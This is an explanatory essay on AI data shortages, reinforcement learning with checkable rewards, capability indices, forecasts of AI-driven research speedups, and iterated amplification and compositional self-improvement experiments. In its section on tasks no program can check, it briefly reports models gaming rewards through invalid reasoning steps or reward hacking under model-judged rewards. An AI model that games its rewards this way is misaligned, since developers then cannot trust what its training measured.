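The number of environments matters less if a model can apply what it learns in one to many others. R1's development gives a rough idea of how well this worked in early 2025. During the RL stage that concentrated on reasoning, its accuracy on the AIME rose by 15 percentage points. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to general requests, rose by 6 points, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell by 4. The final RL stage, which added rewards for general tasks, raised the AlpacaEval score by about 25 points and the ArenaHard score by about 17. R1-Zero did well on difficult science questions, but it had trained on 22,000 science questions.

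SPIRAL's improvement in mathematics and the circuit shortcuts that Qwen3-4B applied to new cases are both evidence of wider transfer. But both transfers were between fairly similar kinds of reasoning. Working out poker odds, for example, is more like solving a mathematics problem than like managing a construction project.

Transformer describes a broader disagreement about this. Davidson thinks that a model could learn how to learn efficiently, and that this ability would carry over even where individual skills don't. He points out that people learn from far less data than AI systems do, and Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in around 20 hours. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that some of the necessary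 data doesn't exist yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to collect enough recordings and longer to learn how to use them.

People can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice partly because they have spent years moving around in the physical world, so the example doesn't show how little practice a model would need. It does show that learning a new skill need not require millions of attempts. The experiments with R1 and SPIRAL are too narrow to show how far language models can reduce the number of attempts they need.

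### Tasks that no program can check

The range of work that programs can check has changed over time. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now lists proof validity among the available rewards, and a program can check it reliably if the proof is in a formal language. Final answers are easier to check than reasoning, but checking only the answer can lead to rewarding the wrong thing. In the letter puzzles, a model could earn the full reward through invalid steps if it ended on the right letter.

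Other problems have a known answer that a model can express in many ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) points out that programs that grade by fixed rules usually mark a partly correct answer as entirely wrong. It proposes using the model itself to judge how well its answer agrees with a reference answer. This makes RL possible in more subjects and gives partial credit, but somebody still has to provide the reference answer.

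Much valuable work has no verifiable answer. People disagree about what makes an essay good, and it may take years to find out whether a research programme was worth pursuing. DeepSeek used a model's judgements as rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage, because training on them for longer encouraged reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. The limit that RLVR avoids in mathematics returns on these tasks, because a model can improve only as far as a person or another model can tell which of its answers are better.

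## Has the data limit slowed progress, and will it?

Measured progress has not slowed. It sped up in 2024 and may have sped up again in late 2025. But much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so progress might have been even faster without the shortage of good text.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one score based on its results on more than fifty benchmarks. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

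Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The pace has held since. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, which would put the gain since GPT-5 at 19 points a year, although scores can move by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index to add models.

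Most of the acceleration comes from reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts their trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The 6-point average combines a slow year and a fast one. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. So non-reasoning models showed no sign of slowing down by early 2025, although RL and synthetic data probably helped them too.

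Comparing models built on the same pretrained model gives a better estimate of what reasoning training adds. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The instruction-following version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 139.0, and the reasoning version from the same month scores 144.8. In both cases the gain is about 6 points, or a year's progress on the non-reasoning trend, with little or no new pretraining text. Some of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers.

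OpenAI also seems to have shifted its effort away from pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released five months earlier, yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher.

The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Three measures had clearly accelerated: the index itself, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a combined score for mathematics. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

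The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL training at these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

### Why steady progress doesn't settle the question

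To know whether limited data has slowed progress, we would have to compare actual progress with what would have happened if there had been more good text. Suppose pretraining adds 6 points a year and everything else adds 9. If pretraining would have added 9 with unlimited text, the shortage slows progress by 3 points a year, even though the total of 15 is nearly double the earlier rate. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

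In a Forethought essay, Tom Davidson argues that limited web text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that RL and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

The move away from pretraining is only weak evidence for his view, because a company with unlimited text might have made the same choice. Developers had barely used RL, which could improve models at low cost, as DeepSeek's small RL budget for R1-Zero shows. Very large models are also expensive to run. Disclosed datasets are still far smaller than Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of text, which suggests that any slowdown so far came from a shortage of the best text rather than of text in general.

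A developer could estimate how much the data limit has hurt its latest model by comparing that model with what its scaling law predicts for the same compute and unlimited new text of the same quality. The leading companies publish neither figure.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to staff and to benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is a rise from about 15 points a year to 29 on Anthropic's version of the index.

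METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and roughly guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a shortage of data isn't about to stop progress, but outsiders can't check it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder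 Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

The size of the speedup is also uncertain. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Like Epoch AI's index, METR's measure covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to turn into RL environments.

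### Davidson's forecast

Davidson divides future AI progress into three phases and thinks data is most likely to cause a serious delay in the first, in which AI becomes able to do AI research as well as people. In the second, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own software very quickly while the amount of compute stays roughly constant. In the third, it learns the other jobs in the economy.

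Apart from the limits on pretraining, Davidson thinks automating AI research may require data that covers more of what researchers do. The web contains a vast amount of code but few records of a researcher deciding which experiment to run. This shortage may not matter much if RL on some research tasks makes a model better at the others, but he thinks RL still generalises fairly poorly. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build RL environments for most parts of the work.

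He is much less worried about the quantity of data in the second phase. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, so the explosion doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. But he expects two other problems to slow this phase. One is the human-quality ceiling, above which developers have to construct better data instead of extracting it from people.

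#### The paradigm tax

The other problem is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Models learn about current AI methods from a huge amount of human writing. For the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, this includes millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as the original paper. If AI systems invent an equally important method, no such material will exist for it. Models that match human researchers on existing methods could then fall behind them on the new one.

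Davidson thinks that if AI wrote a few papers about its inventions and added them to the next model's training data, that wouldn't be enough, because current models need to see a concept in many contexts. The developer would have to either use compute to generate a large and varied set of examples or avoid the unfamiliar method and lose its benefit, and both choices slow progress.

The gains that Kotha and colleagues got from rewriting passages suggest that developers can overcome at least part of this disadvantage. But they tested whether a model could answer questions about a text, which is much easier than using a new training method well enough to improve it.

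Davidson expects the tax to shrink as learning methods improve. Once a model can master a new idea from a short description, it no longer needs the tutorials. AI might then have an advantage over human researchers, who would also have to learn each new technique, because thousands of copies could practise it at the same time.

#### How much slower?

Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, and he argues that they wouldn't stop it from accelerating. In an example in the Forethought newsletter, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the times become 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

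This works only if the handicap is about equal at each step. Call the two times t1 and t2, and suppose data problems multiply them by c1 and c2. Progress still accelerates if

c2 × t2 < c1 × t1, or c2/c1 < t1/t2

In Davidson's example, t1/t2 is 4, so the handicap would have to quadruple between steps to stop the acceleration. If the second step would have taken 80% as long as the first, a 25% increase in the handicap would be enough. So the argument is strong if the explosion would otherwise have been very fast, and much weaker if it would barely have accelerated. Davidson gives reasons to expect the handicap to be the same for both steps, mainly that people can't supply superhuman data for either one. But the compute needed to construct and check a good example could keep rising as the tasks get harder.

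He considers another bottleneck more dangerous, which is that some improvements to algorithms may work only in larger training runs, with more compute and data. He thinks slower progress in algorithms could plausibly prevent an explosion altogether if the pace were halved without growth in training runs. He counts this as a limit on compute, since extra data would be of little use without the compute to train on it.

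### The sceptics' case

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks data will slow the automation of AI research itself. That research includes running enormous computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and judging which ideas are promising. Transformer reports his view that much of the knowledge needed for this work is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even a more efficient learner can't learn from records that don't exist. Reed also doubts that an automated researcher would be as good at inventing new paradigms as at other research, and Davidson's later phases depend on such inventions.

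The way AI companies now divide work between people and AI is consistent with Reed's view. Globaia describes a map of 62 research tasks that Epoch AI published in June 2026. AI already leads in writing code, launching training runs and generating training data. People still choose what to work on, what to release and how to allocate compute. But the map shows who usually does each task, and a company may leave such decisions to its managers even if a model could make them well. METR provides somewhat stronger evidence. It concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

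Davidson argues that AI companies are unusually well placed to fill these gaps. The work happens in their own offices, so they can see where a model fails and build demonstrations or tests for that weakness. At first, people can keep doing the parts with the least data. By his rough calculation, AI that could do as much research as a company's human staff would make overall progress about twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to a doubling, even though people still direct the work, so a large speedup evidently doesn't require full automation.

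Dwarkesh Patel raises a broader objection. He expects models to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field, which would make automating the economy slow even after AI research is automated. Other sceptics argue that synthetic data can't replace these demonstrations, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't simulate it accurately.

Self-driving cars are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main historical example of how real-world constraints slow learning. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, and it could lose a million games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, according to a case study by Narayanan and Kapoor that Transformer cites, but they took decades because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each round of learning could happen.

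The comparison is convincing for work where mistakes are dangerous or results take months to appear. It applies less well to software research, where a failed experiment mostly wastes compute. It is also based on systems that need far more practice than people do, and Davidson's forecast depends on replacing those systems with better learners.

Robotics has the added disadvantage of lacking any equivalent of the web's enormous stock of text, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out. Developers have traditionally made training examples by having a person steer a robot through a task, such as pouring water, while recording its movements and camera images. Recording each example takes at least as long as doing the task.

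### Spending on data

Companies are already paying for some of the missing data. Davidson puts the annualised revenue of Mercor, a marketplace for expert workers, at about $2 billion in mid-2026, and its competitor Surge AI's at around $1 billion. He warns that these figures overstate spending on frontier expertise, because they include the firms' margins, less skilled work and sales to customers that aren't AI developers.

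Investors expect the market for training data to grow. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The race between large models enters its second half"), reports that the data company Snorkel AI passed a valuation of $3.5 billion after its revenue grew 18-fold. Mecka AI pays ordinary people to wear sensors and film themselves doing tasks such as making coffee, then sells the recordings to humanoid robot companies. It reached a valuation of $500 million two years after its founding.

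The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, and Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. That share is about 6.6 trillion tokens before filtering, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the size of the indexed web. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so Chinese developers must already rely heavily on text in other languages.

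The cost of covering every field depends on how much data a model needs for each one. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in a job could record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience. At the rate of around $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers, this would cost about $100 million per occupation if they worked full time, or $100 billion for 1,000 occupations. The real cost would probably be lower, since people could record work they were already being paid to do. But if Patel is right and models need many times more than 300 years of examples, even the richest companies would struggle to pay for the data.

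Some businesses may refuse to sell their data because it protects them from competitors. Davidson gives an example with three companies that together earn $3 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company has the missing data and can demand $4 of that. When all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3, so that company would earn more by refusing to sell. Davidson thinks AI companies can mostly avoid this by training a separate model for each customer and promising not to use the data elsewhere. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

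### The crux

The two sides disagree most about whether human or AI researchers can use digital tasks to develop methods that learn from far fewer examples, and whether those methods will then work beyond those tasks. According to Davidson's notes, current language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. To close that gap, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to learn from about 30 to 330 million tokens instead of 33 trillion. A person who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would encounter that many in 4 to 36 years.

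Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to learn string theory. He therefore expects that if AI finds a better training method using mathematics and code, the method will also work in accounting or medicine, given some data from those fields.

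His examples show that general methods exist, but not that those methods need little data. The transformer works for images and robots only after training on a great many examples of each. Human learning is general and efficient, but evolution took a very long time to produce it.

One reader of Davidson's essay objected that good research judgement at a moving frontier may itself require learning from few examples, because the newest ideas never come with many. If so, AI would need near-human learning efficiency before it could start the explosion that is supposed to produce that efficiency. Davidson replied to a similar objection that human researchers would cover this weakness at first, and that AI could compensate with constant testing and much longer reasoning.

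Current evidence on efficient learning favours the sceptics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience, and reports that they struggle to do so. This is evidence against a fast start to Davidson's first phase, but weaker evidence against his later claims, because he expects automated research to solve the problem.

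A good test would take a learning method developed only on mathematics and programming and apply it, unchanged, to tasks such as using specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. If models reached a professional standard there after about as much practice as a new employee gets, Davidson's view would be much more likely to be right. The sceptics would gain support if each new field kept needing its own large collection of expert demonstrations, especially after AI had taken over most of the research into better learning methods.

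The paradigm tax can also be tested. Researchers could give a model a short description of a training technique invented after the model's training data was collected, then compare how well it improves that technique and an equally difficult older one. A small difference would mean that AI can keep working at the frontier without many human explanations to learn from. A large difference that persisted in newer models would suggest that Davidson has underestimated the delay.

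## How would iterated amplification make better training data, and has it worked?

Iterated amplification is a method for producing better training examples than the model or the people training it could write unaided. In its original form, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the results into an answer that the model learns from. In experiments, the method has worked on puzzles, short programs and factual questions when researchers specified how to split them. There is still little evidence on whether it works for the open-ended problems it was meant for.

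### How the loop works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that have no usable training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. Comparing two designs for a city's transit system is much harder, and waiting to see how each one turned out would take about ten years.

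In their proposal, a human expert H works on such a question with several copies of the current model X. H might ask the copies to compare the designs' costs, usefulness and risks. The question about cost splits further into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then decides how much each answer matters. Amplify^H(X) denotes H and the copies working together. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version of the method as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

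In the 2018 implementation, four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and gives a final answer. The system records everything H does.
2. A second model, H', learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

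The second model, H', saves human time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task.

X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and so on. The amplified system never has to be much better than X. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of X together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from.

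X may find a shortcut that treats the question as a whole instead of splitting it up as H did. This is useful because splitting a problem is often an inefficient way to solve it.

### What distillation saves

If every question splits into three subquestions, and this repeats for d levels, the bottom level has 3^d questions to answer.

Distillation avoids this growth by training a model to reproduce in one step what a slower system does. After one round, X can answer in one call a question that used to need three. In the next round, H asks X three of these harder questions. If X learns perfectly each time, it reaches depth d in d rounds, and each training question takes only three calls per round.

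| Depth | Calls to answer one question without distillation | Calls per training question, added over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 243 | 15 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 30 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 60 |

Training needs many questions, so the saving is smaller than the table suggests. With 10,000 training questions in each of ten rounds, X has to give 300,000 answers, about as many as it would take to answer five questions of depth 10 by splitting each one all the way down. After that, each new question takes one call. The calculation leaves out the compute for training and for splitting questions and combining answers.

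### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the network to look many moves ahead, which usually led to a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training taught the network to pick the search program's move without searching. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

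Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to this one, but theirs has no external measure of success. The rules of Go determine who won, so a search that favours bad moves eventually loses games. In amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits the question and weighs the parts. If H and the copies of X share a mistaken idea about what makes a transit system useful, nothing in the loop corrects it, and X learns the mistake.

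This is also why a person stays involved. X is meant to learn what people want as it becomes more capable, so that nobody has to write a reward function for something as complicated as good city planning.

### Better data, not only more data

Amplification could produce more training examples, since copies of a model can answer questions much faster than a person can. But more examples alone wouldn't take the model far beyond its teacher.

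Suppose a person answers each question after thinking about it for a day. A model trained on enough of these answers could become about as good as she is with a day to think. More answers of this kind would make the model more reliable, but they wouldn't contain anything that takes her a week to work out.

Now suppose that amplification has the same effect as doubling the model's thinking time, and that training loses none of the improvement. After one round, the model immediately gives the answer the person would have reached in two days. After t rounds, it gives the answer she would have reached in 2^t days. After ten rounds, each answer would have taken her 1,024 days, or nearly three years, so she couldn't have written those answers as training examples herself.

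Amplification therefore mainly addresses a shortage of high-quality data, in Davidson's sense of quality. It also produces more data, which helps because a model needs many examples to learn from, but those examples have to come from something more capable than the model.

Longer thinking still adds no new facts about the world. Amplification can help decide which experiment to run, but someone has to run it.

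### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. A short program replaced the human expert and split each question by a fixed rule.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Find its place after half the shuffles, then apply the other half | 7,000 |
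| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
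| Wildcard search | What is the sum of the values of all entries that match a pattern? | Fill in the first blank both ways and add the results | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, X could look up what a single shuffle does. To find where an item ends up after 63 shuffles, the program queries X twice about 31 shuffles and adds one more shuffle. The answers for 31 shuffles depend in turn on answers for 15, 7, 3 and 1. X learned the small cases first, which let the program produce correct answers for larger ones.

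Amplification learned all five tasks, at most modestly slower than training on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table because the rules for splitting questions are much simpler than the tasks.

The experiments showed that the loop can be stable even though the model keeps learning from its own changing answers. They did not test whether people can split interesting questions into subquestions, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also chose training questions that already covered every subquestion the program might ask. With real problems, a developer would have to work out which subquestions will arise and train X on them. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*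 (2018), described the idea as being in its very early stages.

### When should amplification work?

#### Questions have to split

H has to be able to break a question into parts that are easier than the whole, and the answers to those parts have to contain what H needs to answer the whole question. As evidence that this is realistic, Christiano and colleagues note that people in companies and research groups do it all the time. Copies of a model are also easier to coordinate than people, because they have no office politics and can work one after another if the task can't be done in parallel.

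But members of a research group also spend years learning the same subject. A person who thinks about a problem for months builds up intuitions that may be hard to write down, and ten people who each see one small part might never develop them. Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, judged that making a system more capable in this way looked less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. He defines an "obstruction" as any measure of a system that the procedure can't always increase. For example, if spotting a fruitful mathematical idea required months of immersion, this ability could be an obstruction that further rounds would not remove.

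Some of the earliest research tested this condition with people. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied what it called factored cognition, in which people work on small pieces of a problem without seeing the whole. In one format, each programmer worked on a problem for a few minutes, then left notes for the next. These experiments didn't settle whether difficult work can be divided this way.

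In 2021, OpenAI tried the idea on a task with a more obvious structure. It trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise passages of novels, then to summarise those summaries until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the entire novel. The final summaries were usually sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of human-written ones. Books are one of the easier cases because they divide into chapters, but a detail that seems minor in chapter 2 can still explain the ending.

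#### Errors must not compound

If a combined answer is correct only when all m of its parts are correct, and each part is independently correct with probability p, then the combined answer is correct with probability p^m.

| Accuracy on each part | 3 parts | 10 parts | 30 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |

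When errors are rare, an answer built from m parts is wrong roughly m times as often as each part. Repeated splitting makes this much worse. With three parts at each level and 99% accuracy on the basic questions, the final answer is correct 91% of the time at depth 2, 44% at depth 4 and 9% at depth 5. Distillation doesn't fix the problem, because X learns the wrong answers along with the right ones.

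The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of this effect. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level easier, because each of its answers depended on several answers from X all being correct.

H can reduce the error rate by asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer. If a single answer is wrong with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. For e = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so an answer with three parts would be wrong about 0.09% of the time. For questions with three parts, the error rate would then fall with each round instead of tripling, as long as e starts below about 12.7%.

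Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are often not independent. H then has to find errors another way, such as by comparing answers to related questions. In the 2018 experiments, the program returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent. Some tasks can also be done well despite some mistakes. For example, one poor estimate of maintenance costs may not change which transit design looks better.

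### Compositional self-improvement

The most detailed recent test comes from Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They cite the 2018 paper as a precedent, but their loop contains no person and no model of one. In each round, it does the following:

1. Take a problem that is harder than those the model can reliably solve, along with a given way of splitting it.
2. Have the model answer the parts, using earlier answers in later questions where necessary.
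3. Combine the answers by a fixed rule or with the model's help.
4. Discard results that fail a check of their form, without looking at the correct answer.
5. Train the model to solve the remaining problems directly, while also practising the easier ones.

The researchers compared this with direct self-improvement, in which the model trains on its own attempts at the whole problem. They began with three artificial tasks and small models of 14.2 million parameters. In one task, the model had to find a route through a chain of rooms. It first learned to cross single rooms, then trained on chains that grew by one room per round, up to 13. Another model started by adding numbers of 3 to 7 digits and progressed to numbers of up to 23 digits. The last task was to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string, and the maximum length grew from 10 to 83. Direct self-improvement achieved little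 or nothing on the route-finding and addition tasks.

#### Weak components

In the room task, the moves between rooms are fixed, so correct routes through each room always combine into a correct route through the chain. The researchers could therefore measure how much the starting model's mistakes mattered. A model that began with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of only 19.4% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 99.4% reached 80.9%.

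The p^m rule predicts averages of 25% and 96%, assuming that a model solves a chain exactly when it would have solved every room in it and that its errors are independent. Both models did worse, and the stronger one fell further short, which suggests that repeated training itself added errors.

#### Faulty rules for combining answers

Combining correct answers can produce a wrong one. Shin and colleagues made longer sums by joining shorter ones end to end. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377, which is correct. But joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, when the correct answer is 3405. The method fails whenever a digit has to carry from one of the shorter sums into the other.

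With these errors in the training data, accuracy rose for a few rounds and then fell. Removing every example with such a carry restored the improvement. The filter discards many examples, since two random blocks of digits produce a carry about half the time. The trained model could still solve sums of the kind the filter had removed, probably because it had learned to carry digits within blocks.

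#### Missing examples

For the repeated symbols, the rule joins two strings and keeps the longer of their longest runs. The longest run in 01111 is four 1s, and the longest in 11200 is two symbols. The joined string, 0111111200, contains a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four. A filter can remove such cases, but then no remaining example contains a run longer than the longest one in either part.

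The model did well overall, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the parts. More rounds can't solve this, because every round leaves out the same kind of answer. This is a small example of a coverage shortage that wasn't visible in the average accuracy.

#### How accurate do the examples have to be?

Shin and colleagues also derive a limit on the errors. Let ε be the chance that at least one part is wrong, and ξ the chance that the combined answer would be wrong even if every part were right. The share of wrong training examples, ρ, then satisfies

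ρ ≤ ε + ξ

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If ε + ξ is lower than the model's error rate when it attempts the whole problem, splitting produces more accurate examples than direct self-improvement. For instance, suppose a model can solve only 40% of two-part questions directly but gets each part right 95% of the time. With a perfect rule for combining the parts, at least 90% of the combined answers are correct.

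With enough examples and an idealised learner, the new model's error rate after training is at most 2ρ. A perfect solver would disagree with a share ρ of the training examples, so the model that best fits those examples disagrees with at most the same share. The examples are also wrong at rate ρ, and in the worst case the two rates add up to 2ρ. When errors look random, a model can learn the general pattern and do better than its training data.

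#### Bash commands and factual questions

The researchers then tried ordinary language models. In Bash, a language for controlling computers, users can join commands so that each one works on the output of the one before. A 2-billion-parameter model learned 119 single commands, then trained for three rounds on sequences of two, three and four commands. The loop made the training example for "output the first 5 lines, then sort in descending order" by joining the model's commands for the two steps into one line.

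Accuracy rose substantially, including on sequences of five and six commands, which were longer than any in training. Direct self-improvement made little progress. But 30 of the commands never appeared in the training sequences, although the model kept practising them individually. On sequences of two to six commands, the trained model's accuracy depended heavily on whether it had seen those commands in combination:

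| Commands in the test sequence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All had appeared in training sequences | 88% |
| One had not | 73% |
| None had | 46% |

This is less impressive than it may sound, because the instructions already listed the steps in order, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the job.

Factual questions come closer to ordinary reasoning. One question was when the state where the civil rights worker Michael Schwerner died became a right-to-work state. The model first answered that he died in Mississippi, then found that Mississippi became a right-to-work state in 1954. The model trained on questions with two, three and four such steps, using only 512 questions in each round. At test time, it had to answer each question in a single step, using the same kind of passages as in training.

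Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters all improved, while direct self-improvement again did little. Accuracy on four-step questions rose during the first two rounds, before the models had trained on any. The smallest model improved the least. In the first round, 45% of its combined answers were correct, compared with 65% for the largest. People had written the breakdown of every question in advance.

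#### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Combined answers may be most useful for getting reinforcement learning started, because GRPO teaches a model nothing about a problem until some of its attempts succeed. Shin and colleagues asked a small model to apply five operations in a row to a string of letters. With RL alone, the model never produced a correct answer, and so never earned a reward, even when it could generate twice as much text. After brief training on combined answers, it improved steadily with RL. Only 77% of those answers were correct, but this was enough to make success common, and RL could then correct the mistakes.

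The benefit was smaller where RL already worked. On Python programs made of three functions, RL alone reached 54.3%, while RL after the brief training reached 55.6% using half as much generated text.

These results support the central claim of amplification, that a model can learn to do in one step what it could previously do only in several. They also show that this can continue for a dozen rounds when the rule for combining answers is sound and the model starts out very accurate. But the researchers supplied the way to split each problem, and every task had a known answer. The results don't show whether a model can find good splits on its own, which is harder.

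Raising the difficulty gradually also has some theoretical support. Liu and colleagues analyzed models that train on their own correct answers. They found that moving from easy to hard problems gives better guarantees than a fixed mixture if difficulty rises in moderate steps, the starting model is good enough, and there are enough questions. Amplification raises the difficulty in a similar way, but without an external check that the answers are correct.

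### Learning from a better-informed copy

A model can also produce better answers than usual without separate subquestions, by writing out a long line of reasoning or working from a useful hint. Training it to give the same answers without that help is called self-distillation. Shin and colleagues mention an early version from 2024, System 2 distillation, which trains a model on answers it reached in several steps so that it can give them directly.

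In two papers from 2026, one copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees hints, while another copy, the student, doesn't. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This provides far more signal than a single reward at the end of an answer.

#### Hints the model writes itself

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave the model only the names of subjects, such as "college mathematics". The model wrote a question, a worked solution and an answer. It then had to reach the same answer without seeing the solution, and once more after rewording the question. Unlike the teacher, the student did not see the draft solution. The method also discarded questions that the student always got right.

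With Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions changed as follows when the model had to answer without reasoning first:

| Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43.1% |
| 7 | 47.7% |
| 12 | 46.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% |

The model used 285 questions per round, so it reached its best score with about 2,000 questions, all of which it wrote. A hint from a different question raised accuracy only to 40.2%, which suggests the model learned from the content of the solutions.

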